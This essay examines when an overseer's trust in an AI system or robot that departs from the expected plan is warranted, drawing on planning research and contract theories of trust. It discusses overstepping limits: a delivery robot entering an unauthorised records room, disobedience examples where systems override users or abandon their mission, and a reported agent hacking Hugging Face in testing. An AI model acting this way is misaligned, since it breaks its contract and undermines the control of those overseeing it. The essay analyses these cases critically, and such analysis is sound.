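# Warranted and Unwarranted Trust When an AI System Departs from Expected Behavior

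## The overseer, the expected plan and the departure

Trust in an AI system is a person's belief that the system will keep certain commitments, and her acceptance of what may happen to her if it does not. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers study it because people give machines work that they cannot check at every step. People may overlook a system's failures if they trust it too much, or leave a capable system unused if they trust it too little. Judging how much to trust a system is hardest when it does something unexpected. It may have information the person lacks, or something may have gone wrong, and she often has to act before she finds out which.

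The overseer is the person who is responsible for the system's work and can watch it and stop it. Her expected plan is what she thinks the system will do, given her understanding of the task. A departure is any action or plan that differs from the expected plan, and the term does not imply fault. A departure is sound if it completes the task without breaking the system's commitments.

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) model this arrangement formally in *Trust-Aware Planning*. For each task the robot does, a human supervisor either watches or does something else. If she watches and sees an unexpected plan, she may stop it. They assume that she watches less as her trust grows, and that she intervenes sooner the less she trusts the robot and the odder its plan looks.

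### Two models of one task

An expected plan comes from a model of the task. In planning research, the branch of AI that studies how to choose sequences of actions, a model has five parts: the facts that can hold in the world, the actions available (each with its preconditions and effects), the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and the best plan has the lowest total cost. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish the model the robot plans with from the model the human has in mind when she thinks about the robot. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) says the two models can differ in the actions, the starting state or the goal.

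One test case in *Trust-Aware Planning* has a rover on Mars that can hold soil, rock and metal samples at the same time. The astronaut supervising it wrongly thinks it must empty its store before it collects anything new, so she expects a longer plan than the rover needs, and by her model the rover's actual plan cannot work.

A supervisor also has some idea of how the task should be done, whoever does it. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) treats this idea as a third model, separate from her beliefs about the robot. In this framework, she usually considers several versions of what the robot might be, some capable and some not, and gives each a probability.

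Planning researchers measure the gap between expectation and behaviour with an explicability score. The idea goes back at least to *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016); in the notation of *Trust-Aware Planning* it reads

EX(π) = −δ(π_E, π)

where π is the robot's plan, π_E is the plan the human expects, and δ is a distance between the two. A score of zero means that the robot does exactly what she expected, and the score falls without limit as the plans move apart. If several plans would have satisfied her expectations, the nearest one counts. The distance itself is a matter of choice. It can count the actions on which the plans differ, but more often it is a difference in cost, worked out in the human's model.

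An office robot, invented for illustration, carries parcels from room to room. On the overseer's map, the usual corridor takes 30 steps and the route the robot has just turned onto takes 50. The distance is 20, so the score is −20. If crates block the corridor and only the robot's map includes them, the 50-step detour may well be the best plan available in the robot's model, because a plan that cannot reach its goal conventionally has infinite cost. The score is still −20, because it measures the overseer's surprise and depends only on her map.

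*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines a robot's behaviour as inexplicable when its best plan is worse, according to the human's model, than the plan she would have thought best. Much of the field treats this gap as something to close. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) still describes the general goal of interpretable behaviour as keeping the distance low. A robot can close the gap by following the expected plan or by explaining itself until the human's model changes. But the perfectly expected plan is never better for the robot than its own best plan, and is often worse, so a robot that never surprises anyone fails to use some of what it knows.

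Explicable behaviour is also different from predictable behaviour, in the technical sense that Sreedharan and colleagues give the terms. A plan is predictable when an observer who has seen its beginning can work out the rest. They draw a robot that takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. Once it has set off, only one way of finishing remains, so the observer can foresee every further step and still have no idea why the robot went that way. The opposite happens when several equally short routes lead to the goal. Any of them would seem reasonable to her, and she cannot say beforehand which the robot will take. (Legibility, a related term, concerns how well the robot's movements let her tell which goal it is pursuing.)

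### Why a system departs

Suppose the office robot is carrying a parcel to a room at the end of the corridor and turns left before it gets there. It may have better information than the overseer, because its sensors have picked up the crates. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives a household example in which a robot drives to the dishwasher at a moment that puzzles the person watching. According to the robot's stored information, the dishwasher door is closed, and the robot plans to open it.

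A fault can also cause the same left turn, such as a dirty lens that makes the robot detect crates where there are none, or an error in its map. The robot may also turn left because it has a different goal. A colleague may have sent it on another errand, or a badly chosen reward may steer it towards the charging dock.

A robot can also have the right goal and accurate information but exceed its authority. Suppose the corridor really is blocked, and the robot delivers the parcel on time by taking the quickest detour, through the personnel records room, which nobody has given it permission to enter. This case is easy to miss in the planning framework, because a model made of facts, actions, costs, a start and a goal has no separate place for permission. Unless a designer adds the prohibition as a precondition or a very high cost, the route through the records room is a valid plan and perhaps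 the lowest-cost one.

In all of these cases, the overseer sees a robot turning left. They can also occur together, as better information and excess of authority do in the records room. The outcome doesn't reliably distinguish them either, since a robot with a dirty lens may reach the right door by a longer route, and one that has correctly seen the crates may find the detour locked.

People's reactions to a departure depend a good deal on how much of its cause they can see. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues measured the trust of 123 online participants before and after a video of a robot handling blocks. When the robot tried to lift a heavy block and failed, trust fell. Other participants learned that the robot should always work in the easiest way, then watched it clear away red blocks to reach a purple one when another purple block was within easy reach. It finished the job, and trust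 rose. In a third scenario, the robot helped the rival of the participant's friend win a stacking contest. Trust also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and with about 20 people in each group, this result is weak evidence either way. These viewers saw how each job ended, and for the heavy block and the contest they also knew in advance which two kinds of robot they might meet. An overseer has neither piece of information at the moment a system departs from the expected plan.

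Her position is closer to that of the people in the *Trust-Aware Planning* experiment, in which 79 participants, nearly all of them students, supervised a robot running errands such as fetching coffee. The participants' map differed from the robot's. In each of ten rounds, they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, at the risk of losing 200 points if the unwatched robot failed. In one group, the robot always took the best route on its own map. By the last round, that group's average trust was 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though there were good reasons for the robot's routes. Average trust was 0.74 in a group whose robot took the expected route while trust was low and its own best route once trust was high. The groups were small (17 and 24 people before exclusions), but the gap is wide.

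That last fact holds by design. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues assume throughout that the robot plans with a correct model of the task. They acknowledge that the model may be wrong, and say that a robot in that position should not try to get its supervisor to stop checking it altogether. Their framework therefore fits departures that come from better information, but it gives the overseer no way to distinguish these from other departures.

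### Trust, reliance and risk

An overseer may let the robot continue because she trusts it or for some other reason. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) say that a person trusts a system when she perceives it as able to keep a contract (an explicit or implicit commitment) and accepts vulnerability to its actions. For an overseer, accepting vulnerability means leaving the robot unwatched, or watching it do something unexpected without stopping it.

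Trusting a system means accepting a risk, so a person must want to avoid some outcome and believe that the system's failure could cause it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who uses an AI system's credit scores. She does not want a borrower to default, and she knows that a wrong score could lead to a default, though not that it will. An overseer who sends the robot off with scrap paper is not trusting it, since she does not care whether the paper arrives. An overseer who thinks the robot cannot fail is not trusting it either. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust. They went through ERASER, a collection of language datasets that researchers use to study explanations, and found only two or three tasks in which a user would both need the machine's help and suffer from its mistakes.

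Jacovi and colleagues point out, however, that a person can trust a system whose behaviour she cannot anticipate. Otherwise, trust in a departure would be a contradiction. The overseer did not foresee the left turn, but she may still believe that the parcel will arrive and that the robot will stay out of the records room.

Reliance requires less than trust. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) adopts the philosopher Goldberg's definition that to rely on something to behave in a certain way is to act on the supposition that it will. People rely in this sense on ticket sellers, microwave doors and the tide, and need not believe anything about them. An understaffed overseer may rely on a robot she thinks poorly of. Reliance also varies with the stakes, which is why Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues model it as a decision separate from trust.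 Someone who thinks a robot is equally likely to deliver a newspaper or a passport successfully might let it carry only the newspaper.

Distrust is also a belief, and the overseer distrusts the robot if she thinks it will not keep its commitments and guards herself accordingly. On her first morning in the job she may have no opinion either way, in which case she lacks trust in the robot but does not distrust it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) illustrates the difference with a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to repair her car, because the question does not come up.

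All these are attitudes or acts of the person, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. It is how reliably the system keeps a given contract in a given context, whatever anyone thinks of it. People can easily trust someone who is not trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without a medical qualification, and whose patients very probably trusted her. Prejudice can also lead people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it. Whether trust is warranted depends on whether trustworthiness causes it.

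Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. Annette Baier observed that we rely on a stool to hold our weight but have no grounds to feel betrayed if it collapses. On the standard view, trust is reliance plus an extra factor, such as the other party's goodwill or moral commitment. Ryan and Hatherley, whose arguments Durán and Pozzi survey, argue that software has neither. Ryan adds that if trusting a system means only calculating how likely it is to perform, then it is just reliance. Bryson worries that talk of trusting AI helps companies blame their products for their own failures.

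On the other side, Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems. Nickel holds that people trust a system by giving it discretion, while the obligations fall on its designers. Jacovi and colleagues note that users attribute intentions to AI systems anyway, and think "reliance" is too weak a word for the result. Ferrario tries to avoid the dispute by treating trust as a property of reliance. Trust rises as the person spends less effort on monitoring or grows more confident that the system is reliable. On this account, any reliance involves some degree of trust.

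Little of this changes what the overseer needs to find out. Ryan would call her attitude reliance and Jacovi and colleagues would call it trust, but both would want it to match what the robot can actually do. The robot doesn't need goodwill for her to believe it will keep a contract, so the objection about goodwill applies only to the word "trust". Bryson's worry is harder to set aside, because a person has to answer for it if the robot enters the records room. Ferrario's proposal is attractive because an experimenter can count hours of monitoring. But people also stop watching because they are bored or busy, and the count alone can't distinguish those cases from trust.

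### The delivery robot's record

The hypothetical office robot has made 1,000 deliveries. A delivery counts as a success if the parcel reaches the right room and the robot breaks none of its commitments on the way.

| | Deliveries | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot followed the expected route | 900 | 890 | 10 |
| Robot departed from it | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Today the robot sets out with a parcel and turns away from the expected corridor. The overseer's map shows the corridor as clear. She has the record above, a view of the robot's back and a stop button. If crates block the corridor, stopping the robot leaves the parcel undelivered and gains her nothing. If the lens is dirty, or the robot is on its way to the records room, she has only until the next door to stop it.

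## Trust as the belief that a contract will be kept

An overseer trusts the delivery robot to do something in particular, so she needs to know what its commitments are before she can judge the left turn. The robot has already broken a commitment if she trusts it to take the usual corridor, but if she trusts it only to bring the parcel to the right room and stay out of the personnel records, the turn doesn't yet show whether her trust was misplaced.

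### Commitments between people

The idea that trust concerns commitments comes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who was writing about people. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), she held that a person who trusts someone to do something believes that she has committed herself to doing it, and relies on her to do it. A person who distrusts her also believes in the commitment, but does not rely on her to keep it. This account does not depend on the other person's motives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Hawley rejected the view that goodwill separates trust from mere reliance.

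Hawley understood commitments broadly, to include those people have without saying so, because of their jobs or circumstances, and sometimes without wanting them. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, gives the example of someone who answers a question about whether there is beer in the fridge. He has promised nothing, but by answering he commits himself to telling the truth. A person can also trust someone to keep a promise made to somebody else. In one of Hawley's cases, a friend promises your daughter a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine, knowing you will not be able to fetch her yourself. Trust in machines often works this way. The overseer of an office robot may never have dealt with its manufacturer but still count on what the manufacturer promised her employer.

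Hawley uses a Wild West case to separate trust from prediction. An uneasy truce holds in town, but everyone knows that no rules apply in the desert, where two armed strangers, a man and a woman, meet. He may be very confident that she will let him live, but Hawley thinks it would be inappropriate for him to trust or distrust her to do so, because nobody there has promised, even implicitly, to spare anyone. For the same reason, shooting him would not make her untrustworthy, though it would show many other vices.

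The plan the overseer expects is the same kind of prediction. When the robot turns left, her prediction is wrong, but the robot may still have done what she trusted it to do.

Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, agrees that trust would be inappropriate in the desert, but replies that people sometimes trust when they should not. A traveller may wrongly believe that strangers in the desert have a commitment not to shoot one another, and so leave his gun in its holster. He then trusts the other traveller by Hawley's own definition. Users of AI systems can make the same mistake by trusting a system to keep a commitment that nobody has made.

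### Trusting without relying

Tallant had already found a problem with the other half of Hawley's definition. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), he describes a shopper, Hilary, who is choosing a Christmas present. An online shop promises to deliver it on time. She has used the shop before, knows the staff, and believes they will keep the promise. But a local store sells the same thing for less, and she likes to support local businesses, so she buys it there. She believes the online shop has a commitment to deliver on time, but she does not rely on it to do so. Hawley's definition therefore implies that she distrusts the shop, which is plainly false.

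In his other case, Ethel is going on holiday, and her friend Alice offers to water her plants. An hour later another friend, Alistair, makes the same offer. He has been having a difficult time, and Ethel thinks a regular task would get him out of the house, so she gives him the job. If Alice asked whether Ethel trusted her, Ethel could honestly say that she did.

Tallant repairs both definitions. A person now distrusts another only if she holds back from relying on him because she doubts that he is reliable. To trust him, she must believe in the commitment and either rely on him or believe that he would be reliable if called upon. By this standard, an overseer does not distrust the robot if she walks beside it because a new safety rule requires her to.

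Tallant later decided that his repair was not enough. In one example, Elizabeth orders food for a work dinner on which her promotion may depend. A friend then texts her that the company is sincere but incompetent. It is too late to arrange anything else, so she can only wait and hope. She still believes the company has a commitment and still relies on it, so Hawley's definition and the repaired one both imply that she trusts the company. But she now expects the food to be late. Tallant's 2022 account therefore drops reliance and replaces commitment with obligation: to trust someone to do something is to believe that she ought to do it and that she would if called upon. Kelsall also drops reliance but keeps commitment. An overseer who learns about the dirty lens after the robot has gone out of reach is in Elizabeth's position. She still relies on the robot, but both accounts correctly imply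 that she no longer trusts it.

### Contracts for machines

Jacovi and colleagues draw on Hawley's and Tallant's work to argue that all trust between people and AI is trust in some contract. Their definition of trust requires both belief and accepted vulnerability. It fits Elizabeth's case easily, because she no longer believes that the company can deliver. It fits Hilary's case less well. She has exposed herself to no risk from the online shop, so she counts as neither trusting nor distrusting it. This limitation matters little for an overseer, who is exposed to the robot's actions from the moment it sets off.

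Every contract also has a context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those it was trained on and badly on samples with unusual features, although the contract, to classify correctly, looks the same. This makes it hard to say in general whether someone trusts a system. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is positive that his word processor will cope with simple documents and just as confident that it will crash on long ones. He both trusts and distrusts the same program, depending on the contract.

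Jacovi and colleagues argue that to trust a model's correctness is to trust that the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a random guess. A user might still have reason to trust it if its errors follow a pattern and an explanation of the model reveals that pattern. For example, a credit-scoring model might be right about 90 of 100 salaried applicants and 10 of 100 self-employed ones (the numbers are invented). Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can use the scores for salaried applicants and disregard the rest.

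The delivery robot's departures have succeeded 60 times in 100, which is not much better than a coin toss. They would be far more useful to the overseer if she knew what the 60 successful ones had in common. The loan officer can look up whether an applicant is salaried, but the overseer can only watch the robot turn left, and she can't tell from the turn whether the departure will succeed.

Jacovi and colleagues also insist that contracts should be explicit, so that everyone knows what behaviour to anticipate and developers know what they are obliged to provide. They suggest drawing contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover matters such as privacy, accuracy and accountability. They matched the guidelines with the standard documents that developers had begun to publish about their models, but listed no document for five items, including human oversight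 and a fallback plan. An overseer whose robot has just left the expected route would want to read about both.

### Departures and breaches

Suppose the delivery robot's contract is to carry each parcel to its room, enter no room without permission, and stop when the overseer presses the button. An action breaches the contract if it breaks any of these commitments, whether or not the overseer expected it. There are therefore four possible cases, since an action can be expected or unexpected and can either keep or breach the contract.

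| | Within the contract | In breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The robot takes the usual 30-step corridor and delivers the parcel. | The robot cuts through the records room, as it has done every Friday for a month, and the overseer has come to expect it. |
| **Unexpected** | Crates block the corridor, and the robot delivers the parcel by a permitted 50-step detour. | The robot cuts through the records room for the first time, to deliver the parcel on time. |

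An overseer is most likely to overlook the Friday shortcut, because it does not surprise her. Even a perfect prediction does not make it permissible. A breach also does not have to cause any loss. Kelsall describes a woman, Sally, who trusts Joanne with a secret. Joanne tells Arabella, who dies in a car accident before she can spread it. The secret is safe, but Joanne has still betrayed Sally. Likewise, the robot breaks its contract by crossing the records room even if the parcel arrives on time and no file is out of place.

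An overseer who stopped the robot only when it left the expected route, and did so every time, would have prevented its 60 successful departures and allowed all 10 failures on the expected route.

How far a system can depart from expected behavior without breaking a contract depends on what the contract specifies. If it specifies only an outcome, such as "get this parcel to the fourth-floor office", the system can choose its route, so the detour around the crates is allowed. If it specifies a method, such as "go down the corridor and take the second door", any other route is a breach, and when the overseer expects the prescribed route, every departure from expected behavior is a breach. People accept contracts this strict for some machines. A factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence of motions is useful because it does nothing else, though it will also carry on when the part it should pick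 up is missing.

An advantage of method contracts is that the overseer can check them during the work. She can see at the first turn whether the robot has left the prescribed route, but she learns whether the parcel has arrived only at the end. A contract on outcomes alone is also too permissive, because it would let the robot go through the records room to reach the fourth floor. The contract above is a compromise that fixes the outcome, rules out a few methods, and lets the robot choose among the rest.

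### Agreeing to disobedience in advance

A contract can even provide for actions that contradict a direct instruction. Guide dogs, for example, are trained to put the handler's safety ahead of the handler's commands, so a dog told to go forward will refuse if a car is coming. The handler may not expect the dog to stop at that moment, but he accepted beforehand that it would sometimes disobey, and he relies on it to do so even when the refusal surprises him.

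*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that designers should give AI systems the capacity to disobey, and describes what disobedience would mean at six levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system ordinarily does | Disobedience at that level |
|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | A factory arm repeats fixed motions. | The arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience. |
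| L1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections. | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. |
| L2: occasional autonomy | A robotic vacuum cleans a room it has mapped. | It refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path. |
| L3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot closes a wound and hands back to the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. | It pauses the surgeon's own suturing when it detects bleeding. |
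| L4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence. | It crosses a restricted safety zone in an emergency. |
| L5: full autonomy | A digital agronomist runs a farm. | It switches the farm to a type of plant outside its original mission. |

The guide dog that refuses to cross is at L2. When it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, it briefly controls where they both go, which puts it at L3.

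Some of these examples are easier to write into a contract than others. Refusals are the simplest, because a mistaken one usually does little harm. A dog that stops for no reason wastes a few seconds. The warehouse robot's contract needs an exception to the constraint, agreed beforehand, for emergencies of a certain kind. Without that exception, crossing the zone is a breach, however well it turns out. No exception could cover the agronomist, since it abandons the mission the contract was about. Mirsky says that at L1 the user decides whether to accept a correction, but in the grammar checker example the program overrules the user. A lawyer who had chosen an unusual wording on purpose would reasonably call that a breach.

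Mirsky also describes a model, developed with Peter Stone, of how a system might decide when to disobey. The system has standing objectives, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the current instruction, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan fits the standing objectives. If the two conflict, it proposes another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the instruction. A guide robot might find that the next turn is safe, but that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. It can then suggest a different route straight away instead of waiting to refuse at the kerb.

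In contractual terms, the standing objectives are the contract, and an instruction is a request made under it. This works only if the system has the objectives it is supposed to have. Mirsky recommends that research begin by assuming the system and user fully share their objectives, that designers clearly define where the system may act alone, and that humans keep ultimate control. Assuming shared objectives is a reasonable way to begin research, but it leaves out one of the overseer's worries, that the robot may have turned left in pursuit of some other goal. Mirsky also acknowledges the risk that people could exploit a system's capacity to disobey by getting it to override its own safeguards.

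### What serves as a contract for an AI agent

AI agents that work with files, websites and other software have no single written contract. The closest thing to one is the task instruction, which usually specifies an outcome but not a method. For example, a programmer who tells an agent to make a failing test pass rarely adds that it must not delete the test.

Permission settings cover part of the gap by letting a user or administrator decide what an agent can open or change and when it has to ask. They work more like locks than commitments. A robot that stays out of a locked records room has not shown that it would stay out if the door were open. The settings are also often broader than the task. An agent may need access to a whole mailbox to arrange one meeting, but that access doesn't authorise it to answer the other emails.

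Developers' published behaviour documents are meant to deal with cases that neither the instruction nor the settings cover. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is one such document. The October 2025 edition lists "staying within bounds" and controlling side effects among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's explanation of the document, *our approach to the model spec*, adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. As a contract, this is closer to the kind that specifies an outcome, with a general limit on methods.

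OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and gave judgment a larger role. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need sound judgment for cases their instructions do not cover, and that they must also stay faithful to what people intend and accept human oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that being faithful does not mean obeying to the letter. It also lists the changes most relevant to departures from expected behaviour: clearer guidance on authorisation, explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and making the control and communication of side effects a user-level principle. If users can adjust user-level principles, two overseers of the same agent may be working under different contracts.

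Under a document like this, a detour around crates would be acceptable, but a trip through the records room probably would not, because it is unauthorised. It is less clear what the robot should do if the parcel contains urgent medicine and the records room is the only way through. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so neither the model nor the reader learns what to do when the considerations conflict. He finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, which he thought solid.

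It is also doubtful whether a document like OpenAI's Model Spec is a commitment at all. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the text, and that the update followed OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. On Hawley's view, as Kelsall presents it, people take on a commitment when they invite others to depend on them. A company that publishes its aims and warns that its models fall short of them invites only limited dependence. An overseer can still use the Model Spec to decide whether a given action was a breach, but it gives her much less reason to believe that breaches will not happen.

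### Whose commitment it is

A more basic objection to the whole approach is that machines do not make commitments. Neither a broken-down car nor Baier's stool can betray the person relying on it, though Kelsall points out that the car's buyer could fairly accuse a salesman who lied about it of betrayal. If Hawley's definition applies literally, anyone who trusts a robot falsely believes that it has a commitment, like the traveller who thinks that strangers in the desert have agreed not to shoot.

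Jacovi and colleagues reply, in effect, that the commitment belongs to the salesman. They use the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, and they hold that an AI system has no intentions and is only capable or incapable of maintaining a contract. This seems right, and it also accounts for rules that the developer never heard of. The robot's manufacturer may well have promised that the robot will keep out of any room the customer marks as forbidden. That promise would cover the overseer's rule about the records room, even though the manufacturer promised nothing about that room in particular.

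The reply does mean that she has to judge both whether the manufacturer stands by its promises and whether the robot can keep them. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as trust between people and leave it outside their theory. Trusting a person also differs in practice from trusting a robot. People sometimes rely on someone they doubt, hoping that this show of confidence will give that person a reason to live up to it, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. This can work on a new employee, but it won't clean a robot's lens.

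Another problem with implicit contracts is that the parties may understand them differently. The overseer may assume that an office robot will stay out of confidential rooms, while the manufacturer assumes that customers will mark those rooms on the map. Neither thinks they have been careless, but the robot drives through the records room. Jacovi and colleagues warn that users may assume a contract the developer never meant to uphold. They call the resulting trust unwarranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness did not cause it, and recommend that developers state their contracts. A system can also reveal its assumptions as it works. Infobae describes an example from the revised Model Spec in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. Similarly,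 the overseer could correct a robot that announced "corridor blocked, going through records", if she heard it in time.

Even a precisely stated contract can leave out part of what people wanted. Jacovi and colleagues give fairness as an example. Researchers have several formal measures of fairness, each covering a different aspect, and no system can satisfy them all.

No one can write a contract that lists every case. The crates were not in the robot's contract, and next week it may encounter a flood or a fire drill. A general commitment partly solves this problem because it covers cases that nobody listed. A guide dog's handler, for example, does not need a clause about electric scooters. But the more general the commitment is, the harder it is to tell when the system has broken it. If the contract is to use good judgment, the overseer and the manufacturer can look at the same trip through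 the records room and disagree about whether it was a breach.

A contract can also specify what the system should do in cases the contract does not cover. Mirsky's surgical robot closes the wound by itself but returns control to the surgeon on any deviation from the standard procedure. Its designers only had to make sure that the robot would notice a deviation, without foreseeing each one. Such a clause helps an overseer because the system asks her about many cases in which it would otherwise have acted unexpectedly. But people find frequent interruptions intrusive, and a robot that stopped to ask about every crate would save her little work. The clause also depends on the robot's ability to detect that something is out of the ordinary. If a dirty lens makes a robot detect crates in an empty corridor, it will take a detour that its contract allows, without asking her.

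## Warranted trust: trust caused by trustworthiness

An overseer can be right to expect the delivery robot to keep its contract, but for a reason unrelated to how well the robot works. For example, she may trust it because she likes the tidy map on its screen. If a dirty lens makes the robot work less well, the screen will look as tidy as before, and she will trust the robot just as much.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust like hers unwarranted because the robot's trustworthiness does not cause it. They identify causes by asking what would happen if someone intervened. Her trust would be warranted if an engineer could, at least in theory, change how much she trusts the robot by changing its ability to keep the contract. Likewise, distrust is warranted if the robot's inability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues welcome warranted distrust because it lets people use a system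 despite its flaws.

### The polished interface

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts an AI model to make correct predictions and sees it only through a graphical interface. Polished interfaces and good models often come together, because a project with a large budget can pay for both. A user who judges the model by its interface will therefore be right fairly often. But if the developer damaged the model and left the interface alone, her trust would fall only if it was based on the model's performance. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues, who found that an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

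Unwarranted trust in a good system may never be betrayed. If the delivery robot keeps succeeding 95 times in 100 until the company retires it, the overseer who trusts it because she likes its screen will do as well as a colleague who has studied its record. But her trust gives her no protection if the robot changes, and she would trust a much worse robot with the same screen. Her colleague's trust is warranted because it is based on the robot's 950 successes in 1,000 deliveries, but it can still be betrayed, since about one delivery in 20 will fail.

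According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists judge trust between people by its result, so trust was justified if the other person did not betray it. One reason is that it is hard to say whether someone was trustworthy if she was able and willing to keep a promise but then caught a cold and couldn't. Jacovi and colleagues think that AI systems do not raise this difficulty, because they have no real intentions and their capabilities are well defined. This is not very convincing, because a robot that correctly detects the crates and then finds the detour locked has had the same kind of bad luck as the person with the cold.

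A better reason to prefer the causal definition is that the overseer cannot apply the sociological one in time. She learns whether the robot has betrayed her trust only after the delivery, when she no longer has to decide about the left turn. The sociological definition is also too generous because it judges trust by results. Of the robot's 100 departures, 60 succeeded, so if an overseer allowed all of them without checking, her trust would count as justified 60 times.

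### Appropriate and justified trust

Researchers use several similar terms for well-placed trust and do not always agree on their meanings. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found "calibrated trust" in 16 of them and "warranted trust" in six. They define appropriate trust as a match between how trustworthy a person believes a system is and how trustworthy it actually is. They point out that appropriate trust need not be warranted, because the match can be accidental. Their example is a shopper who trusts a website because of its attractive design and knows little about the quality of the products.

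Trust can also be warranted without being appropriate. An overseer's trust may rise and fall with the robot's performance but always be too high, which is a failure of calibration.

"Justified trust" is the most confusing of these terms. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust justified when a person's behaviour towards the system suits its trustworthiness. One paper they reviewed defines it instead as users' ability to reliably predict the model's output. Under that second definition, nobody could have justified trust in a departure, since the overseer did not predict it.

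### Testing for warrant

Asking people how much they trust a system does not show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose an experiment that measures a person's trust, changes the system's real trustworthiness, and measures her trust again. The experimenter can make the system less or more trustworthy, and may even replace the model with one that is always right. The more her trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

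Suppose two overseers, Nadia and Ruth, work with identical delivery robots, and each rates her trust at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer then changes the robots' maps overnight without telling either of them, and two weeks later asks both women to rate their trust again.

| | Robot's success rate | Nadia's trust | Ruth's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alteration | 95% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
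| Two weeks after | 60% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Change | −35 points | −0.30 | −0.02 |

Nadia and Ruth gave the same first answer, but Nadia's trust depended on how well the robot worked and Ruth's hardly did. Ruth's drop of 0.02 may not be a response to the robot, because people seldom give the same answer twice. The engineer would need a comparison group whose robots stayed the same, to see how much trust changes on its own.

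The alteration must also not change how the robots appear. If the altered robots jerked and hesitated, an overseer who had trusted her robot because it drove smoothly would also lose trust, and the test would wrongly classify her trust as warranted.

There has been little research of this kind. Jacovi and colleagues mention an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust, and they call the methods in this area underdeveloped.

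### Problems with the causal definition

Trust usually has several causes. Nadia may trust the robot because of its record, a colleague's recommendation and its quiet motor. Her remaining trust of 0.50 might all come from the robot's performance, since it still completes 60 deliveries in 100, or part of it might come from the motor. To find out, the engineer would have to break the robot completely. If Nadia's trust then settled at 0.20, that 0.20 came from something other than performance.

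Trust can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose Ruth has read the robot's record and found it excellent, but would trust the robot just as much on her colleague's word. If the robot's performance declined, she would still trust it as long as her colleague kept recommending it. Her trust is therefore unwarranted under the definition, although she looked at the right evidence. Such cases are a problem for any theory that identifies causes by asking what would have happened without them. Here the result seems right for practical purposes, because Ruth would have trusted a bad robot if her colleague had recommended it.

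A more serious problem is that almost anyone's trust meets the definition, which requires only that some change in the system's ability could alter that trust. Even Ruth would presumably stop trusting a robot that delivered nothing for a month. The definition also doesn't specify which way trust has to move. A failing robot might slow down and look careful, and if an overseer trusted it more as a result, that trust would count as warranted. The three-step test is more demanding because it measures the response to a particular change. A stricter definition would require trust to move in the same direction as trustworthiness, in response to changes that matter for the contract, and soon enough to be useful.

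How soon the overseer's trust can adjust depends on how much she sees. Once the robot's success rate has dropped to 60 per cent, the chance that five deliveries in a row succeed is about 8 per cent (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). If she watches every delivery, she will probably see a failure within hours. If she checks one delivery a day, she will wait two and a half days on average for the first failure, and one failure is not unusual for a robot that has always failed one time in 20. A trusting overseer also watches less, so she takes longer to discover that the robot no longer deserves her trust. When the robot turns left, even well-founded trust is based on how it worked in past weeks, so it may miss a recent change, such as a lens that got dirty this morning.

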